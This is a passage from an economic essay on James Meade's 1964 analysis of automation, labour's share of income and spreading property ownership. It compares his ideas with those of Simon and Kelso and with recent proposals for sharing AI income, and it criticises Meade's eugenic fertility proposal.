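In an appendix, Meade worked out what would happen if wages grew at a steady rate and the return on property stayed constant. Property grows when its owner saves part of the income from it. Someone who earns 6 percent on property and saves half of any extra income adds 3 percent a year to the property this way, or somewhat less if saving rates fall as people grow richer. If wages grow faster than that, each person's property eventually settles at a fixed ratio to earnings. If wages grow more slowly, income from property outgrows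 earnings without limit.

Meade thought it very likely that wages would grow fast enough as long as labour kept a roughly constant share of national income. But automation might reduce that share. This would do harm in two ways, by making property a more important source of income and by making it harder for people without property to catch up.

### Unemployment and low pay

Meade's discussion of what he called a "Trade Union State" links the low pay that concerned him with the unemployment that worried Americans, since the same fall in the demand for labour can cause either. Suppose that automation has reduced the demand for labour, and that unions or the law hold the real wage everywhere above labour's marginal product. Employers will offer fewer jobs. If the government then raises total demand, prices rise until the real wage falls back to the level at which everyone can find work. To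 keep the wage up, the government would have to tolerate unemployment, which Meade was willing to call "technological". If nobody holds the wage up, everyone works, but pay falls and the owners gain.

The remedy favoured by the Council of Economic Advisers could thus restore full employment without addressing Meade's problem. More spending puts idle people and machines back to work, but once they are all busy, it does not raise what an additional worker can produce.

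Unions might also protect wages only in the automated industries. Meade thought this might do little damage to employment in some of them, because a machine that needs a fixed crew needs the same number of workers whatever the wage. But workers shut out of the protected jobs would crowd into other jobs and push down pay there. Society would divide into wealthy owners, privileged workers and underprivileged workers.

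Meade thought shorter hours, on which the American commission could not agree, were a better way of holding up wages because everyone could have some work. But he suggested that "unemployment-sharing" was a more accurate name than "work-sharing". Shorter hours would prevent people who wanted to work longer from providing services that other workers would gladly have bought. He preferred to let wages settle at their efficient level and to change who received the income from property.

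### Simon's argument that wages rise

Meade's darkest case, in which wages actually fall, ran into a strong objection the following year. Herbert Simon argued in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that technical progress should normally raise wages, and Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Under competition its price, set at 1, just covers the costs of making it:

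wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Here w is the wage, a the labour needed for one unit of output, b the capital needed for it, and r the rate of interest, which is the return on capital. If an invention reduces a or b while r stays the same, the costs add up to less than 1. Firms then expand and compete for workers, which raises the wage until the costs add up to 1 again. As long as the interest rate is constant, Simon wrote, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages".

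He allowed one exception, that wages could fall if an invention saved labour but needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

Simon's argument concerns the level of wages, and labour's share can fall while wages rise, so Simon could be right about wages and Meade about shares. Suppose that each £1 of output uses up 60 pence of capital. At 10 percent interest that costs 66 pence, which leaves 34 pence for wages. Income after replacing the capital is 40 pence, of which labour gets 85 percent. Then a new machine raises the capital needed to 70 pence and cuts the labour needed by two-thirds. Capital now costs 77 pence, and the remaining 23 pence pays for a third as much labour, so the hourly wage doubles. But income is now 30 pence, of which owners get 7, and labour's share has fallen to 77 percent.

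The argument also assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same rate of interest and that only labour is in fixed supply. The second assumption fails for Mauritius, where land was scarce, and might fail for a rich country short of some natural resource. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on the Digitopoly article, reported that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by assuming that capital is less readily available. Korinek and Suh (2024), who model progress towards AI that can perform every human task, likewise find that wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages in their model may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate.

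### Labour's share since the 1960s

The American automation scare came when labour's share of income was close to its peak. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the official series for businesses outside farming back to 1947. The highest figure is 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960. That was during a recession, when profits are usually low, so starting there makes the later fall look larger. The share was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent.

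The labor share has now fallen below that range. It dropped from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 percent in the second, another record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by a further 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent. Corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter alone, and Crosby notes that unemployment was relatively low. Meade warned of this combination, in which people have jobs and owners take a growing part of the income.

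Simon has nevertheless been right about average pay, which has risen a great deal. Output per hour in American business has more than tripled since 1960, while labour's share has fallen to about four-fifths of its level then. Average hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell, has therefore more than doubled.

The labour share doesn't show how earnings are divided among workers, though, because it counts a chief executive's bonus in the same way as a cleaner's wage. American men's median earnings fell steeply after 1969, but labour's share slipped by only a few points over the next thirty years. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from widening gaps between workers rather than from owners taking more. In Meade's formula this would appear as a rise in l, the top group's share of earnings, which he held constant when working out the effects of automation.

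Statisticians disagree about how to measure labor's share of income. They have to decide how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop. The International Labour Organization's series, in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working, but it starts only in 2004. A narrower American measure counts only employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half.

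Both American measures also include the money that firms must spend to replace worn-out equipment, which is nobody's income. Meade subtracted this money, so 52.8 percent can't serve as q in his formula. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings do, so the official figures probably exaggerate how much owners have gained.

Automation is only one possible cause of the decline in labour's share of income. *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2017) attributes about half of the decline since the 1950s to automation, because the share of income going to computers and communications equipment grew as labour's share shrank. Other economists blame the market power of large firms or the weakness of unions. Many studies have found that firms do not replace workers with capital as readily as the automation explanation usually requires.

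In Britain, labour's share peaked in the mid-1970s, when profits were unusually low, and fell until the mid-1990s. Since then, it has had no decline comparable to the American one. The two countries have had access to much the same machines, which suggests that technology alone did not determine labour's share.

The concentration of wealth has also changed differently in the two countries. The richest 1 percent of Americans held about 23 percent of household wealth in 1989 and a little over 30 percent in 2025, by the Federal Reserve's estimates. Economists dispute how large the increase has been. Some estimate wealth from the income people report for tax. This method exaggerates the wealth of the rich if they earn higher returns, as Meade believed, unless it adjusts for the difference. In Britain, the levelling that Meade recorded continued for about two decades after he wrote, partly because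 many more families became homeowners. The top 1 percent held 42 percent of personal wealth in his figures for 1960 and has held roughly a fifth in recent decades.

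## A guaranteed income or a share of the capital

If most income comes from machines, a government can tax their owners and pay the money to everyone else, or it can spread ownership more widely. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution relied mainly on the first approach when it asked for a guaranteed income, and the national commission's income floor was a more modest version. Meade thought Britain also needed to spread ownership.

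Meade used the name "Welfare State" for a system that taxes the incomes of the rich to supplement those of the poor. He preferred it to keeping wages artificially high, but thought it had two defects. To make incomes much more equal through this system alone, a government would need exceptionally steep income taxes, which would discourage people from working, saving, innovating and taking risks. He admitted that economists disagreed about how large these effects would be.

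Paying everyone, instead of only the poor, avoids the penalty on earning that the American commission had found in welfare, but it needs far more revenue. A payment to every citizen worth 30 percent of average income requires a 30 percent tax on all income, on top of the taxes that fund everything else. In a 1989 article quoted in Citizen's Income Trust's *On Citizen’s Income and related topics*, Meade said that an adequate payment might raise the basic rate of British income tax from 25 to 80 percent.

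The second defect would remain even if taxes did not harm incentives. Meade argued that property gives people bargaining power and independence because they can live on their capital for a time, so they can turn down a bad job or defy an official. People without property must keep working for an employer or keep qualifying for a benefit. This argument is strongest against means-tested benefits. The memorandum's guaranteed income would have had no such conditions, though a later Congress could still have cut it.

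A government can send transfers within weeks to a worker who has just lost a job and has no savings, but spreading ownership takes decades. Wider ownership doesn't avoid heavy taxes either, since Meade's own plan needed an annual tax on wealth and steep duties on inheritance.

Equal ownership would also have paid little at first. By Meade's corrected figures, all personal income from property in Britain came to about £2,700 million in 1959. Divided equally among 52 million people, it would have given each person £1 a week, or about a sixth of average income. Property would pay much more in the automated economy he feared, but a tax on its owners would also raise more. Meade largely accepted the case for keeping transfers, and meant most of his reforms to supplement existing welfare policies.

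### A property-owning democracy

Meade asked his readers to imagine an automated economy in which private property had somehow been divided equally. He called this a property-owning democracy. Everyone would draw a large part of their income from property, and investment trusts and insurance companies would pool small holdings to spread the risks. Work would become "rather more a matter of personal choice". Employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant jobs, while people who wanted to paint or write could do so on a lower income without starving. Personal services would flourish, but the people providing them would be the equals of their customers, unlike the servants in his darker scenario.

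Meade proposed, above all, to reform inheritance taxes. British estate duty ranged from 1 percent on estates of £5,000 to 80 percent on those over £1 million, but the rich could avoid it by giving their property away before they died. The duty also depended only on the size of the estate, so it gave them no reason to divide a fortune among many heirs. Taxing each bequest by its size would encourage them to do so, but a rich man could still leave his money to a hundred people who were already rich.

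Meade therefore considered a duty that rose with the wealth of the person receiving the money, and worked out a scale for it:

rate of duty = (B + K) / (B + C)

B is the bequest, K is what the heir already owns, and C is a constant, which he set at £100,000. The rate could not exceed 90 percent, and the state would waive the first £1,000 of duty. On a bequest of £50,000, an heir who owned nothing would pay about £15,700, one who already owned £50,000 would pay £32,300, and one who owned £100,000 would pay £44,000.

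The drawback is that people who expected to inherit would have less reason to save. Meade's final programme instead based the tax on the total each person had received in gifts and bequests over a lifetime. A donor could then reduce the tax by choosing people who had inherited little, and nobody would pay more for having saved.

He was less sure about education. Free elementary schooling had made earnings more equal, but universities select their students. If they selected purely by ability, the ablest would earn the most and accumulate the most property, and inequality might increase.

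### The Socialist State and its dividend

Meade's other alternative was what he called a Socialist State, in which the public owns the property and the government pays the income from it equally to all citizens as a social dividend. The Citizen's Income Trust describes a 1935 paper for the Labour Party in which Meade had already proposed such a dividend.

The state does not have to run the factories for this to work. Meade distinguished between the property a government manages and the property it owns free of debt, and measured net public ownership as:

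(property managed by the state − national debt) / all property

In Britain the state managed about £21,000 million of the country's £50,000 million of property, or 42 percent, but it owed £28,000 million. Its net share of the property was therefore (21 − 28)/50, or −14 percent. Private citizens held £57,000 million in property and government debt, more than the value of all the real property in the country. Meade wrote that, in terms of who received the income, Britain was "an anti-Socialist State". A government could also do the opposite, managing almost nothing but owning most of the country's wealth by lending to private firms or to the trusts that held their shares.

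Raising this figure would let the government cut taxes or pay larger benefits, because it would owe less interest or receive more profit. But Meade did not want the state to own everything. A social dividend comes from the government, so people who had only the dividend and their wages would lack the independence that private property gives.

A government also could not provide that independence by handing out its own debt. Meade imagined it giving every citizen £1 million in bonds and taxing everyone to pay the interest. Everybody would be a millionaire, but tax rates would approach 100 percent and nobody would bother to work. He concluded that the best arrangement was a mixture of public and private property, with the private part divided much more equally. He could not say where the right balance lay, but had a "hunch" that Britain needed considerably more net public ownership.

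To get there, he considered a single levy on everybody's property. But people would stop saving if they expected another, and a levy large enough to convince them that it was the last would be very hard to carry out. He preferred to run a budget surplus every year with the help of an annual wealth tax, and to use the surplus to pay off debt or buy investments. A wealth tax falls on idle cash as well as on risky ventures, so he expected it to discourage enterprise less than a tax on investment income would. This method is slow. A surplus of 2 percent of Britain's 1959 national income, about £385 million a year, would have taken 18 years just to bring net public ownership up to zero.

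Meade later hoped that the community would own half of the nation's assets, according to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. In 1985 a working group of the Social Democratic Party, which he advised, proposed that companies give a public fund 1.5 new shares each year for every 100 existing ones. The party adopted the idea of such a fund the following year, over its leaders' opposition. If the fund kept all its shares and companies issued no others, it would own about 14 percent of each company after ten years and half after 47.

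### Meade's six points

Meade ended his 1964 book with a programme of six measures:

1. a progressive tax on the total that each person receives in gifts and inheritances;
2. the extension of death duties to gifts made during the owner's lifetime;
3. an annual tax on wealth, to produce a budget surplus for paying off the national debt or buying public investments;
4. encouragement for small properties, through profit-sharing, investment trusts and the sale of council houses to their tenants by instalments;
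5. equal educational chances for children of equal innate ability;
6. a reduction in the fertility of low earners relative to high earners, by making contraception available to all and raising taxes on childless people with high earnings compared with those who had children.

The sixth measure was eugenic, and Meade openly defended it as such. He believed that pay would become a better guide to innate ability as schools and opportunities improved, and he wanted a humane policy to "restrain the reproduction of those who are innately ill-fitted" to succeed in society. He ruled out compulsion. As a side benefit, he expected large fortunes to be split among more heirs and small ones among fewer.

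Making contraception available to everyone needs no such justification. The proposal's aim is wrong because it treats the children of poor people as less desirable than the children of the rich and makes pay a test of who should become a parent. The proposal was also badly supported. Meade explained that earnings depended heavily on schooling, family money and luck, yet he listed the measure alongside the reforms that were supposed to make pay a fairer guide to ability. He used a table by the psychologist Cyril Burt to illustrate how intelligence passes from parents to children. According to a note added in 1992, critics had severely attacked the table for slipshod methods, but the general pattern would almost certainly hold.

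Meade's main practical worry was that able and enterprising people would move to countries that let them build larger fortunes. He thought this would force any single country to moderate its reforms, so he wanted the liberal countries to reform at roughly the same pace. Otherwise, governments might resort to controls on movement. In 1991, according to the Citizen's Income Trust, he suggested that the European Community might pay all its citizens a modest basic income, which national governments could top up.

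### Kelso's plan to buy the machines on credit

The share-buying scheme that *Life* mentioned in its reply to the memorandum came from Louis Kelso, a San Francisco lawyer, and the philosopher Mortimer Adler. They set it out in detail in *The New Capitalists* (1961).

A household with little or no savings would borrow from a bank to buy newly issued shares in several companies. The bank would hold the shares as security. The dividends would pay the interest, an insurance fee and, gradually, the loan, after which the household would own the shares outright. If the dividends fell short, the borrower would owe nothing more. A new public body, the Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation, would cover the bank's loss, much as a federal agency already insured home loans.

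Established companies would also have to pay out all their profits, so that they could expand only by selling new shares. This would have been a drastic change, because in 1959 share sales supplied only $2.5 billion of the $47 billion that American corporations raised for investment, and most of the rest came from their own funds.

The plan depends on shares earning more than the loans cost. Suppose a household borrows $10,000 and pays 6 percent a year in interest and insurance. If the shares pay 10 percent, the household clears the debt in about 16 years. If they pay 8 percent, it takes about 24 years, and if they pay only 6 percent, the household never repays any of the principal. Shares tend to earn more than loans because they are riskier, and under this plan much of the risk would pass to the insurance fund. A varied portfolio would protect the fund against the failure of one company,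 but not against a slump in which most companies cut their dividends.

Kelso and Adler claimed that this kind of finance could work largely without savings, because banks could lend newly created money. But they also wrote that consumer credit would have to shrink at the same time to prevent inflation. Consumers would then be saving, by giving up things they would otherwise have bought on credit.

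Kelso had little patience with full employment as a goal. In a 1964 address to title insurers, printed by their association, ALTA, he described a digging machine whose four operators could do the work of 5,000 men with shovels. In his view the machine did the work, and the four operators had no more right to the income it produced than the 4,996 people it had replaced. He and Adler estimated that capital produced at least 90 percent of American output, while labour received 70 percent of the income. Output cannot be divided between capital and labour in this way, because the machine digs nothing without its operators. Meade's rule for wages avoids the difficulty because it depends only on how much an additional worker would add. In practice Kelso and Meade wanted much the same policy, with competition setting wages and income from property making up for low ones.

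Meade and Kelso disagreed about who should pay. Meade would have taxed existing fortunes. Kelso told the title insurers that there was "no justice in redistribution" and insisted on strict protection for existing property, so his plan would spread ownership only of new capital. Existing shareholders would still have lost something, because companies could no longer have used retained profits to expand on their behalf. Kelso and Adler also suggested giving new owners first choice of the safer shares.

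Kelso thought all households could own capital in perhaps 10 to 20 years. But even if all $47 billion had gone into shares for the country's 51 million households, each would have received about $920 worth a year. After 20 years at that rate, a household would have held about $18,000 in shares. Once it had paid off the loans, the shares would have brought in $1,100 a year at 6 percent. Meade's inheritance taxes would have worked slowly too, since they would have taken effect only when owners died or gave their property away.

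Kelso and Adler also wanted borrowers to meet educational requirements that would rise gradually. They hoped this would encourage learning and ensure that people used their new leisure well. The requirements would also have excluded many of the workers with little schooling whom the memorandum's signers most wanted to help.

### Sharing the income from AI

Proposals for sharing the income from AI divide in the same way. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" that will make saving unnecessary. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in July 2026, Paolo Natali argues that retraining and compensation can give only temporary relief, and that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. Natali reasons that a cheque cannot replace the identity people get from their work, but neither can a dividend. Meade's argument about bargaining power is a better case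 for ownership.

The economist Richard Freeman had earlier argued for employee ownership in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their pay. They keep the income and gain free time if they own the robot, but must look for other work at lower pay if somebody else does. Freeman favours giving workers shares, stock options or part of the profits, and reports that firms which do so perform better on average.

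Such schemes reach only people who work for the right firm. Natali mentions a contractor in Ohio who lost database work to a software subscription. Shares in the contractor's former clients would not bring in any of the software company's profits. Employee ownership also ties workers' savings to the firm that pays their wages, so they can lose both at once. According to the Citizen's Income Trust, this is partly why Meade's later work combined workers' shares with a social dividend, which would stay steady when other income fluctuated.

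A public fund avoids both problems by paying everyone from a wide range of investments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from such a fund, built from oil revenue. The dividend was close to $1,000 around 2013, according to openDemocracy, and $1,000 in 2025, which is a useful supplement but not enough to live on.

Individual accounts start even smaller. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for American children and provided $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Its reasons had little to do with AI. If the money grows by 6 percent a year, it will be worth about $2,850 when the child turns 18, enough to bring in about $170 a year at the same rate.
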